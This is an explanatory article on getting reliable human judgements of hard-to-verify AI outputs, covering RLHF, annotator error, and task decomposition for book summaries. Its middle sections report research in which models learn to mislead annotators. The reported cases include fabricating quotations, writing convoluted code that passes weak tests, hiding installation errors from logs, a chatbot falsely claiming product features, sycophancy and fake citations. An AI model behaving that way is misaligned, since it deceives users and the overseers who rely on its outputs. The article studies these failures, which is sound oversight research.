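# Getting Reliable Human Judgements of AI Outputs That Are Expensive to Verify

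## Why some outputs are expensive to judge

Developers train large language models partly on human opinion. Annotators (called labelers, raters or evaluators in some papers), who are usually paid contractors, compare two answers that a model gave to the same request and mark the better one. Training on tens of thousands of these marks makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer people choose. The marks are useful only if annotators can tell which answer is better. They mostly can, within a minute or so, when the answer is a short reply to an everyday question. But properly checking a summary of a whole novel, a statement about how two collections of ten thousand texts differ, or a program in a language the annotator has never learned takes hours or is beyond the annotator's ability. The developer then gets a guess based on how the output looks. Since about 2016, researchers have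 been looking for ways to get better judgements at a cost developers can afford when training a model.

### How human judgements train a model

Annotators write demonstrations for the model to imitate, and they make comparisons, judging which of two outputs for the same task is better. Comparisons are quicker. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had the same annotators do both for summaries of book passages, and the comparisons came in three times as fast. People can also compare things they can't produce themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about an hour of human choices between short video clips.

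Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the usual way to train language models on comparisons. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that scores outputs as people would. Finally, the language model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use a reward model because reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people can supply. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, humans gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

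The reward model assigns each output a single number, r. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects those numbers to comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose summary A scores 2 and summary B scores 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that an annotator will pick A 73% of the time. The prediction is 50% when the scores are equal and about 95% when the gap is 3. Only the gap matters, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the predictions. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' Elo points giving the odds of a win.

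To fit the scores, developers minimise a penalty equal to −log of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. If annotators kept choosing B, fitting would narrow the gap between the two scores and eventually put B's above A's. The training data record only the annotators' choices, so the penalty reflects which summary was better only as far as the annotators could tell.

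RLHF is now only part of this stage of training. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves performance in domains where a correct answer can earn the reward directly, while RLHF is used for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify. Human judges therefore matter most for outputs that can't be checked automatically.

### Short posts, where annotators can read everything

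The method had an early success on a task that was quick to judge. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. Posts were at most 512 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and summaries had to be under 48. An annotator could read the whole post and both summaries in a few minutes. The team paid annotators by the hour rather than per comparison, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and had them write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post, because ambiguities are easier to notice that way. The team collected 64,832 comparisons. Annotators preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size that had only been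 trained to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

Even under these conditions, the judgements were noisy. Annotators agreed on 72% of the training comparisons, where chance would give 50%. On one well-studied subset, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. When the researchers discussed a comparison first, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of that rise may have come from people deferring to colleagues, but the rise suggests that much of the disagreement occurred because one reader had noticed things that another had missed.

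Because the posts were short, anyone who doubted a judgement could reread the post and settle the factual part of it. The researchers also redid comparisons themselves to check each annotator's work, and gave the annotators the results as feedback. Both kinds of checking are much harder when the source is a book.

### What makes an output expensive to verify

A careful judgement comes from someone with the time, knowledge and access to check an output fully, and a hurried judgement comes from someone who lacks at least one of these. An output is expensive to verify when careful judgements cost so much that a developer cannot buy enough of them for training and uses hurried ones instead. The same output can be cheap for one annotator to verify and expensive for another, and a developer that can afford a check ten times may not be able to afford it fifty thousand times.

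The time needed to compare two outputs varies widely. Contractors for Christiano and colleagues needed three to five seconds to choose between two video clips. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work products, experts in the relevant occupation took over an hour on average for each comparison, roughly a thousand times as long. At an hour each, the 64,832 comparisons in the Reddit project would take one person more than thirty working years. Even with that much time, the *GDPval* experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, about the same as annotators reading Reddit posts, though the tasks are too different for that similarity to mean much.

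The framing in terms of verification comes from Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Active Programming by Example with a Natural Language Prior*. In a short paragraph on related research, they wrote that as AI takes on more complex tasks, it becomes more important to determine human preferences over "model outputs that are expensive to verify". Their two examples were summaries of full books and natural-language descriptions of distributional properties, which are statements about what a large body of data is like. Their own paper was about programs, and each of these three kinds of output is expensive to verify for a different reason.

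Book summaries are expensive to judge because the source is long. The books that Wu and colleagues used for training averaged over 100,000 words, and they estimated that collecting data by having people read the entire book would cost more than 50 times as much as their own method. An annotator who has the right page can quickly check a claim that two characters marry. Omissions are harder to check, because only someone who knows the whole book can tell that the summary has left out an event central to the plot.

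A description of a distribution is a claim about a population, such as that one set of news stories is more often about sport than another. Anyone can read the stories, which are short, but no single story can confirm or refute the claim. If 30% of the first set and 20% of the second are about sport, an annotator who reads ten stories from each will see an average difference of ten percentage points, with a standard error of about nineteen, so quite often the sample from the second set will contain more sport stories than the sample from the first.

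Even a short program can be expensive to judge, because the annotator may not be able to read it. Zhong and colleagues show two database queries for a request to find the first names of students who own both a cat and a dog. The faulty query lists the first names of cat owners and the first names of dog owners, then keeps the names that appear on both lists. If Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, it returns "Alice", although no Alice owns both. More time doesn't help an annotator who doesn't know the query language, so Zhong and colleagues asked annotators to judge what a program does and never showed them the code. Experts also make mistakes. When the team re-examined 240 requests from Spider, a standard collection with queries written by database experts, they corrected the queries for 61 of them.

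*AI Alignment (2023)*, a survey of the field, attributes the difficulty to the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what the system does. It puts book summaries under complexity, alongside code. That seems slightly off, because a person who has read the novel needs no special training to judge a summary of it, and the obstacle is mainly time. The distinction matters because dividing the work among several people reduces the hours each must spend but doesn't supply a missing skill. Some tasks demand both time and skill, such as judging a summary of an entire sub-field of science, the example Wu and colleagues open with. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2023)* also warns that people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time, so a large budget does not guarantee a careful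 judgement.

### Origins of the problem

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described this problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, before anyone had applied it to language models, and called it scalable oversight. Their example was a robot that cleans an office. The owner wants an office that would still please them after a few hours of detailed inspection. Nobody can inspect for hours after every training episode, so the developer relies on quicker checks, such as whether the owner seems happy on walking in, or whether there is "any visible dirt on the floor". A robot can do well on those checks and badly on the inspection.

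"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed giving a cleaning robot the expensive evaluation on a small share of episodes and having it learn which easier-to-obtain signals predict that evaluation, and under what conditions. The paper argued that a robot trained this way would have reason not to sweep a mess under the rug, since doing so would break the link between the owner's reaction and the expensive evaluation. This argument assumes that the rare inspection is reliable and that the inspector looks under the rug. That assumption is reasonable for an office but is in doubt for a program that even experts misread.

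*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)* expects human oversight to remain expensive. Even if people can find out whether a given action of a very powerful model is acceptable, doing so for every action in training would cost too much, so cheaper, less accurate AI judges have to fill in. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate (2026)* describes the field's usual formal version of the problem, which represents what people want as a function that is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. This is a stronger assumption than in the office example, where the owner could have done the inspection given a free afternoon. The paper criticizes existing theory for concentrating on how a person could certify an AI's answer and neglecting how a model learns the right function in the first place.

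### Taste and fact in the same judgement

Which of two outputs is better is sometimes a matter of taste, as when two accurate summaries differ only in tone. Other comparisons depend on a fact, such as whether the source supports what the summary says, a property researchers call faithfulness.

This difference determines how to handle disagreement between annotators. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, annotators who provide evidence about some fact, and annotators who have authority, as representatives of the public, to settle how a system should behave. If annotators are providing evidence about an objective fact, disagreement means somebody is wrong, and taking the majority answer is defensible. If the aim is to learn what a population prefers, the disagreement is part of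 the answer, and a developer should record the percentage who chose each option, not only the winner. High agreement is therefore a sensible target for questions of fact but a misleading one for preferences. Coyne classifies the Reddit project as extension because Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments".

Their instructions show how complicated it is to judge a summary. Annotators had to weigh essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, giving more weight to the items higher on the list, but had no fixed rule for trading one against another. The paper prints one comparison that divided them. In the text being summarised, a woman writes that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, she fears she will break down in front of her future mother-in-law, and her bridal party is hard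 to organise. One summary includes a doubt she never expressed, about whether to try on dresses at all, but it also covers the bridal party. The other is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and giving offence. Four annotators chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one.

That result contains four mistakes if the annotators were voting on faithfulness, but it may be a fair division of opinion if they were voting on which summary is more useful. The reward model is trained the same way in both cases, because a comparison records only the choice. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and treating each in the way that suits it. Stiennon and colleagues did something similar in their evaluations, where annotators rated coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality from 1 to 7. A summary with any unsupported statement, however small, could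 score at most 5 for accuracy.

Annotators are more likely to confuse how well an output reads with whether it is accurate when accuracy takes a lot of work to check. Someone who hasn't read a book can tell whether a summary of it reads well, but not whether it is accurate. An annotator in a hurry will probably judge the summary by how well it reads.

### Random error and shared error

The obvious remedy for unreliable judgements is to collect more of them. Suppose five annotators each have a 70% chance of picking the right output, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

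10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 ≈ 0.84

Five mediocre judges make one fairly good judge, and with more of them the figure climbs towards 100%. This is Condorcet's jury theorem.

Now suppose the annotators are all wrong on the same 30% of comparisons, the ones where the wrong summary is confident and fluent and none of them has read the book. Each annotator is still right 70% of the time, but so is a majority vote of five annotators, or of five hundred. The annotators also agree with each other every time, so a developer who measured quality by agreement would not notice a problem.

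Real annotators fall somewhere in between. If 20% of comparisons fool everyone and each annotator is right 87.5% of the time on the rest, individual accuracy is again 70%, but a majority of five reaches only about 79%, and adding more votes cannot raise accuracy above 80%. Stiennon and colleagues found that, on their Reddit posts, taking the most common answer of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. A majority of three independent judges, each with a 72% chance of agreeing, would have reached about 81%. The shortfall could come from shared error, the researchers' own inconsistency, or a mixture of easy comparisons and near ties, and these figures are not enough to distinguish between those explanations.

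Reward model fitting has the same gap. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. This caps every predicted probability at 95%, however large the difference in score, and stops a few careless clicks from distorting the fit. It does not correct a mistake that annotators make consistently. If they cannot check the facts and choose the more fluent of two summaries 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula scores the fluent summary about 1 higher in r, whether or not it is accurate. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would make the estimate of that difference more precise but would not remove the bias.

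## What training on hurried judgements does to a model

A reward model learns the mistakes that annotators share, and training a language model to score highly on it makes those mistakes matter more. If a confident wrong answer scores as well as a correct one, training can make the language model better at sounding right without making it more accurate.

### Three rewards

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The true reward is what the developer wants, such as a working program, and careful judgements can usually establish it. The human reward is what individual annotators approve in the time they have. The training reward is an automatic proxy for the human reward, usually a reward model, and is the only one the training algorithm uses.

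Suppose a model answers half of a set of hard questions correctly. Annotators approve 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so they approve 65% overall. If the model learned to answer 80% of the questions correctly, and annotators kept approving right and wrong answers at the same rates, overall approval would rise to 80%. It would also rise to 80% if the model still answered only half the questions correctly but learned to write wrong answers that annotators approve 70% of the time. A reward model that predicts approval would give both changes the same average score, and training will tend towards whichever is easier to learn. If annotators could check properly, and approved only 5% of wrong answers however well the model wrote them, polishing the wrong answers would not raise approval.

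A model is reward hacking when it scores well on a reward without doing what the reward is meant to measure. This is often easy to see. Wen and colleagues mention a summarisation model trained to maximise ROUGE, a score that counts words shared with a reference summary. The model's summaries were barely readable. Hacking the human reward is harder to notice, because a developer who spot-checks a few outputs has the same weaknesses as the annotators. It is also harder for a model to learn, because the training algorithm only has the proxy's scores. The model will learn to mislead people only if tricks that raise those scores also work on people. They might well, since the proxy is fitted to people's judgements.

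### Annotators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out a mathematical version of this for annotators who are perfectly sensible but lack information. A model does something, and the annotator sees only part of it, such as a log file. The annotator forms a belief about what probably happened and judges accordingly. Two values then matter for any course of events s:

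G(s) = the true value of what happened

G_obs(s) = the average of G over everything the annotator thinks may have happened, given what they saw

The annotator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with G_obs in place of the true score, G, so even with unlimited comparisons the reward model learns G_obs (up to a constant). Training then maximises the average of G_obs, when the developer wanted to maximise the average of G. Lang and colleagues write these averages as J_obs and J.

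The annotator can be wrong in two directions. The overestimation error is E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), and the underestimation error is E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). Lang and colleagues use these to define two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to a reference model, which here is the one that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation: average E⁺ is higher than the reference model's, and so is J_obs. The model looks better because the annotator overrates it more.
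- Overjustification: average E⁻ is lower than the reference model's, and so is J. The annotator underrates the model less, but the model does worse work.

Overjustification is the less obvious of the two, since informing people is normally good. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor going through last week's work. The advisor is better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

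The paper's main example is an agent that installs software on a computer. It has just installed graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and can now try to install a second package, CUDA. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, but hiding a failure subtracts one more point. The annotator sees only the log, which looks the same whether the agent hid a failure or stopped after installing the drivers.

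In the first case, the installation works half the time, and an annotator who sees only the drivers in the log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. The annotator therefore values that log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. If the agent tries the installation with errors hidden, its true average is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, but its apparent average is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. In the second case, the installation works only 10% of the time, and an annotator who sees only the drivers is 90% sure that the log hides a failure.

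| What the agent does after the drivers | True value, case 1 | Apparent value, case 1 | True value, case 2 | Apparent value, case 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA, logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA, hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In case 1, the agent should try the installation and log any errors, but hiding them (deceptive inflation) looks better. In case 2, it should stop, but stopping looks suspicious, so it attempts an installation that will probably fail to have something to show in the log (overjustification). When Lang and colleagues ran both cases with a simulated annotator, standard RLHF selected the behaviour with the highest apparent value each time.

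More suspicious annotators would not simply fix this. After a failure, the honest log scores −4, and the bare log scores 1 − 6q from an annotator who thinks a hidden failure has probability q. Hiding the failure therefore scores higher whenever q is below 5/6, or about 83%. An annotator suspicious enough to remove that advantage also penalises an agent that sensibly stopped, as in case 2.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever the best-looking model is not the truly best one, provided that what happened fully determines what the annotator sees. The proof uses the identity G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻. The best-looking model has a higher J_obs than the truly best one and a lower J, so its average E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This means its average E⁺ is higher, its average E⁻ is lower, or both. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation,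 and a lower E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

The result depends on the annotator not knowing how the model behaves. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how often the agent hides failures would discount bare logs correctly, and J_obs would equal J. Lang and colleagues built a correction that accounts for the annotator's beliefs. It found the best behaviour in three of four test cases, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in case 1 because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so the comparisons cannot fully separate the values of those two outcomes. The correction also requires the developer to know the annotator's beliefs exactly, which nobody does in practice.

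An annotator who judges a summary of a book without having read the book is in much the same position as the one reading the log. They can't tell from the summary alone whether it leaves out an important event, such as a murder.

### Three minutes per question, ten per program

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF has this effect on real people. They needed tasks where the annotators would struggle but the researchers would know the right answer, so they used QuALITY and APPS. QuALITY is a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model had to choose between the correct answer and the most popular wrong one, then argue for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already settled which answer was correct. APPS is a set of algorithmic programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only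 if it passed all of them.

The models were small, at about 7 billion parameters. The team first trained them to imitate good answers and programs, then used reinforcement learning. For the questions, they tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on judgements that people made, without a time limit, of arguments about answers. The general one was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users enter their own prompts and say which of two models replied better.

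Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for APPS, so they based the reward on how annotators checked programs in a pilot. The annotators mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the team rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the annotators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between annotators (0.63). The correlation between the verdicts and actual correctness was only 0.49.

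Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes per answer, and most people take about fifteen minutes to read a 5,000-token passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own tests. The team had started with 45 freelancers and 20 students and dropped the careless ones after a training round. Annotators earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. They judged both models' outputs on 250 questions and 250 programming problems.

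RLHF raised approval in all three settings but barely changed correctness. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how models respond to rewards, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. The table shows how the annotators' accuracy changed. A false positive is a wrong output that an annotator accepts as right. Wen and colleagues measured the false positive rate only on items that both versions of the model got wrong.

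| Setting | Change in approval (points) | Annotators' error rate | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, the annotators would have done better by tossing a coin.

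The annotators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's output as the other model's. On the questions they used the full three minutes for both models, and on the programs they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of annotators, depending on the setting, so the result wasn't driven by a few gullible people. The evidence is weakest for programs, where there were only ten annotators and the p-value was 0.049.

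Wen and colleagues' most useful check, reported in an appendix, was to repeat the training with the true reward, which the model earned only for correct answers or programs that passed every test. Annotators then judged 160 of the same items. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the proxy. On the questions, annotators often said they were unsure, because nothing had trained the model to argue persuasively. So the increase in misleading answers came mostly from the choice of reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

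### How the wrong answers became convincing

Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but RLHF made the fabrications more convincing. One question was about what would happen if funds went to open-access journals. The original model supported the wrong answer with vague reasoning about publishers' costs. The trained model supported the same answer with what looked like quotations from the passage, including figures in billions for the British and American economies. An annotator agreed, writing that the ["statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct"]. The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The original sometimes started arguing for one answer and ended up arguing for the other, which exposed the faulty argument, and its errors about cause and effect were easier to spot.

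After training, the model's programs changed in ways that got past the annotators' usual checks. Annotators liked to look first for code that would crash on unusual input. In a problem about a cinema clerk giving change, the original model's program looked back at the two previous customers without checking that there had been two, and the annotator caught the error straight away. The trained model's program included that check and was still wrong, but it passed all five tests the annotator wrote.

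The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. In one pair of programs, the original model's passed 58.3% of the APPS tests and had a separate checking function, where annotators could easily find the error. The trained model's passed only 26.8%, but its nested loops were so hard to follow that the annotators gave up reading it and relied on the tests they ran, all of which it passed. A reward for passing two easy tests would favour programs like this, even though the reward doesn't depend on whether a person can read the code.

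Wen and colleagues also tried a classifier designed to detect bad behaviour from a model's internal activations. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the models from this experiment.

### The reanalysis

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), a post on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, disputes how much the experiment shows about ordinary RLHF. When Chandna and colleagues reran the question-answering training with the original code, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But their trained models each chose one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5%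 of the time.

The likely reason is that the code cut each story to fit a limit of 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it judged that 86–88% of the cut stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the language model's argument. Training could therefore improve only how the argument sounded, since the language model usually had no way to find the right answer and the reward model had no way to recognise it.

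Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup for the general reward model. They gave the full story to both models, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can take much longer inputs, and had the model reason before answering. With a model that could find the right answer and a reward model that could recognise it, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

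Chandna and colleagues also tried the new model and prompts with the story cut short again and withheld from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the missing text explains most of the difference in accuracy. But they no longer saw reward hacking, which they defined as reward rising while accuracy falls. The change of model or prompts must therefore have mattered too, although in their summary they attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text. They did not test the two changes separately. Their definition is also stricter than the effect Wen and colleagues reported in people, where approval rose and accuracy hardly changed.

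They did not repeat the human study, retrain with the task-specific reward model, or retrain on the programs. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem because it also never received the story. For the programs, they found that the code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited the model's answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Each of their repaired runs took about three days on eight high-end processors, and they had an academic budget.

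They also grant that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in deployed products that trained on users' reactions. But they argue that this experiment provides little evidence about how often it happens in standard RLHF with paid annotators, and that the reported effects are probably much too large.

Jiaxin Wen, the first author, told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model didn't have the story because the human judges in earlier work didn't have it either. Wen and colleagues regard the flaws as part of the design, since real annotators also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues answer that the earlier judges had other help in working out whether an argument was right, and that the paper never mentions these choices. The second complaint is slightly too strong, because an appendix table lists the reward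 model's inputs and the story isn't among them, though a reader could easily miss what that implies.

The reply justifies withholding the story from the reward model better than it justifies withholding it from the language model. For the reward model, it is a reasonable, if extreme, way to imitate people who have no time to read the story. For the language model, it doesn't imitate anything about annotators. A model that summarises a novel usually has the novel, and the worry is that it knows things the annotator doesn't. Neither side tested the questions with a language model that had the story and a reward model that didn't. Both models lacked the story in the original experiment, and both had it in the repaired one.

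The dispute doesn't undermine the human measurements. Whatever caused the model's behaviour, annotators with three minutes and the full passage accepted many more wrong answers from the trained model. The results on programs also look more reliable than those on questions, because the model usually had the whole problem and the reward closely matched what annotators did. The experiment can't be used to estimate how much ordinary RLHF misleads people when the model has the information it needs.

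### Later experiments

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, come closer to that situation, though with a simulated judge. They trained shopping chatbots that could see the full specifications of three products. A larger language model played a customer who could not see the specifications and had to ask. It chose a product or declined to buy, and compared conversations before finding out whether the purchase was any good. As training went on, satisfaction rose but the true value of the purchases fell until it was negative, so customers would have done better on average to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K screen that two of the products had one, when neither did.

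Liang and colleagues then let the simulated customer see the outcome of the purchase before giving feedback. Both satisfaction and true value went up, and the chatbot now told the customer that none of the products had an 8K screen. In a study with real people, participants who used the chatbot trained this way did better and were more satisfied. However, they only used the finished chatbot, and the judgements that trained it came from a model.

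Other studies find similar patterns. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of responses got a perfect satisfaction rating after RLHF, a 48% increase. On a shopping benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and more true but misleading statements. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models rewarded only for changing a listener's mind. When the listener was stubborn, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six within 100 training steps. Because the models were rewarded directly for persuasion, this result shows how fast a model can learn to fabricate, but not how often ordinary annotators would encourage it.

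The best-known case from a real product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. In Lambert's example, a user claimed to be both a god and a prophet, and the model congratulated them. Anyone can see that this was a bad reply, so it shows a model telling people what they want to hear rather than annotators being unable to check.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines how consistently real annotators rate harmful content. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This suggests that the human reward is unreliable even before a model trains on it, but the study doesn't measure what training does.

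Fake citations are a good test case because a made-up reference looks as good as a real one until someone checks it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared openly available models before and after the later stages of training, using 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Naboulsi also built a preference model that used only surface features of the citations, not whether the sources existed. It preferred the later models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

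This fits the idea that unchecked judgements reward fabrication, but Naboulsi's answer to the title question is "possibly, but not proven". The later models may just be better at following instructions, and so produce citations when asked even if they don't know any. A further prediction, that fabrication would rise most on the questions where it was most tempting, failed. Naboulsi notes that showing the reward is the cause would require changing it during training and seeing whether the fabrication changes. Wen and colleagues made that kind of comparison when they trained on the true reward. The comparison would be worth repeating with a model that has the whole source and annotators who don't have time to read it.

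## Judging a book summary one part at a time

An annotator who has no time to read a novel can still judge a summary of two pages of it. In task decomposition, a developer splits a task into smaller ones whose answers help a person do or judge the whole, and splits those again if they are still too big. At OpenAI, Wu and colleagues used this method to train a model to summarise entire novels, using judgements from annotators who hadn't read the books.

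### Two proposals from 2018

The project grew out of two earlier proposals. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described iterated amplification, a training method meant for questions too large for one person to answer or judge. A person breaks a question into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of a model, and uses the copies' answers to work out an answer to the original question. Developers then train the model to predict that final answer. Once the model can do roughly what the person and the copies did together, the person gets copies of the improved model and can use them to answer harder questions. The model answers at random at the start, so it first learns to answer questions a person can answer unaided, then questions one step harder.

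The method's first test was on five algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one of them, the model had to say where an item ends up after up to 63 rounds of the same reshuffling of 64 items. If σ is one round, the program splits the question like this:

σ³²(x) = σ¹⁶(σ¹⁶(x))

You can find where an item is after 32 rounds by finding where it is after 16, then finding where an item starting from that place is after another 16. Halving five times reduces 32 rounds to one, which the program can look up. The model learned each of the five puzzles from between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that this doesn't show whether people can usefully break up real tasks.

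*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) applied a similar idea to judging and called it recursive reward modelling. Its example is a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so a helper model summarises the plot, checks the spelling, describes how the characters develop and assesses the prose. The user then judges the novel with that help. Developers train the helper on human judgements too, which is feasible because each of its tasks is easier than writing a novel.

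The paper acknowledges two weak points in the proposal. First, the list of things to check must be complete, because training can push the novel in any direction on an aspect that nobody assesses. Second, the helper's mistakes must not lead to bigger mistakes in the model it helps to train, and the paper leaves open whether they would.

A tree of book summaries fits both proposals. The model writes the summary of the whole book from summaries of its parts, and an annotator can judge it against those same short summaries.

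### From 200 passages to one summary

In general, a model would have to learn both how to split a task into smaller ones and how to complete the original task once it has their answers. Wu and colleagues only had to train the second skill, because a fixed program splits the book, preferably at chapter boundaries and blank lines, and every task left for the model is summarisation.

An average training book had about 200 passages and about 20 tasks at the next level. Each task above that level combines up to eight summaries, so about three more tasks cover the book, and a last one produces the final summary.

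| Level | Tasks in an average book | What the model summarises | Longest summary allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passages | about 200 | about 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| First level | about 20 | usually 10–13 passage summaries | 192 tokens |
| Second level | about 3 | up to 8 first-level summaries | 384 tokens |
| Whole book | 1 | the second-level summaries | 384 tokens |

The model therefore takes about 224 tasks to reduce a novel of about 120,000 tokens to a summary of at most 384 tokens. Text from the novel appears in 200 of these tasks, and in the other 24 the model has only its own earlier summaries.

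A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense on its own, so the model also receives the summaries that come just before it at the same depth of the tree. The version of GPT-3 the team used could take in 2,048 tokens at a time. After a 600-token passage and room for a 128-token summary, that leaves about 1,300 tokens, enough for ten earlier summaries at full length, or more if they are short. When the model summarises passage 150, it therefore has summaries of the last ten or twenty passages but nothing from chapter one. The team also tried supplying the preceding text instead of summaries, but this worked worse because so little of it fitted.

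Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the best available model over a book to fill in the tree.
2. Pick one task from the tree.
3. Show an annotator the input for that task. The annotator either writes a demonstration or compares summaries that the model wrote.
4. Train the model on the result, by imitation for demonstrations and by RLHF for comparisons.

The order of the tasks matters because each improvement to the model changes the inputs to every task higher up the tree. A model that has learned to summarise passage summaries written in one style will receive a different style once those summaries improve. The team therefore started with passages from the openings of books, then added the first task of the next level, and later drew tasks from the whole tree. They judged informally when the model was good enough to move on.

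Reinforcement learning also had to start from an imitation-trained model each time. The team considered continuing from an earlier reinforcement-learning model, but found that these models lost variety in odd ways. One tended to begin summaries by saying that some character "reflects".

### What annotators looked for, and how long it took

Wu and colleagues gave annotators three main criteria. Coverage meant that the summary should include only important things and omit nothing more important. Accuracy meant that it should reflect the passage faithfully. Coherence meant that it should not be confusing when read without the passage. A fourth criterion, abstraction, meant describing larger arcs and themes where possible instead of just listing events. It mattered mostly higher in the tree, and annotators decided for themselves how much weight to give it. When they wrote summaries, they marked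 uncertainty in square brackets, as in "[maybe]".

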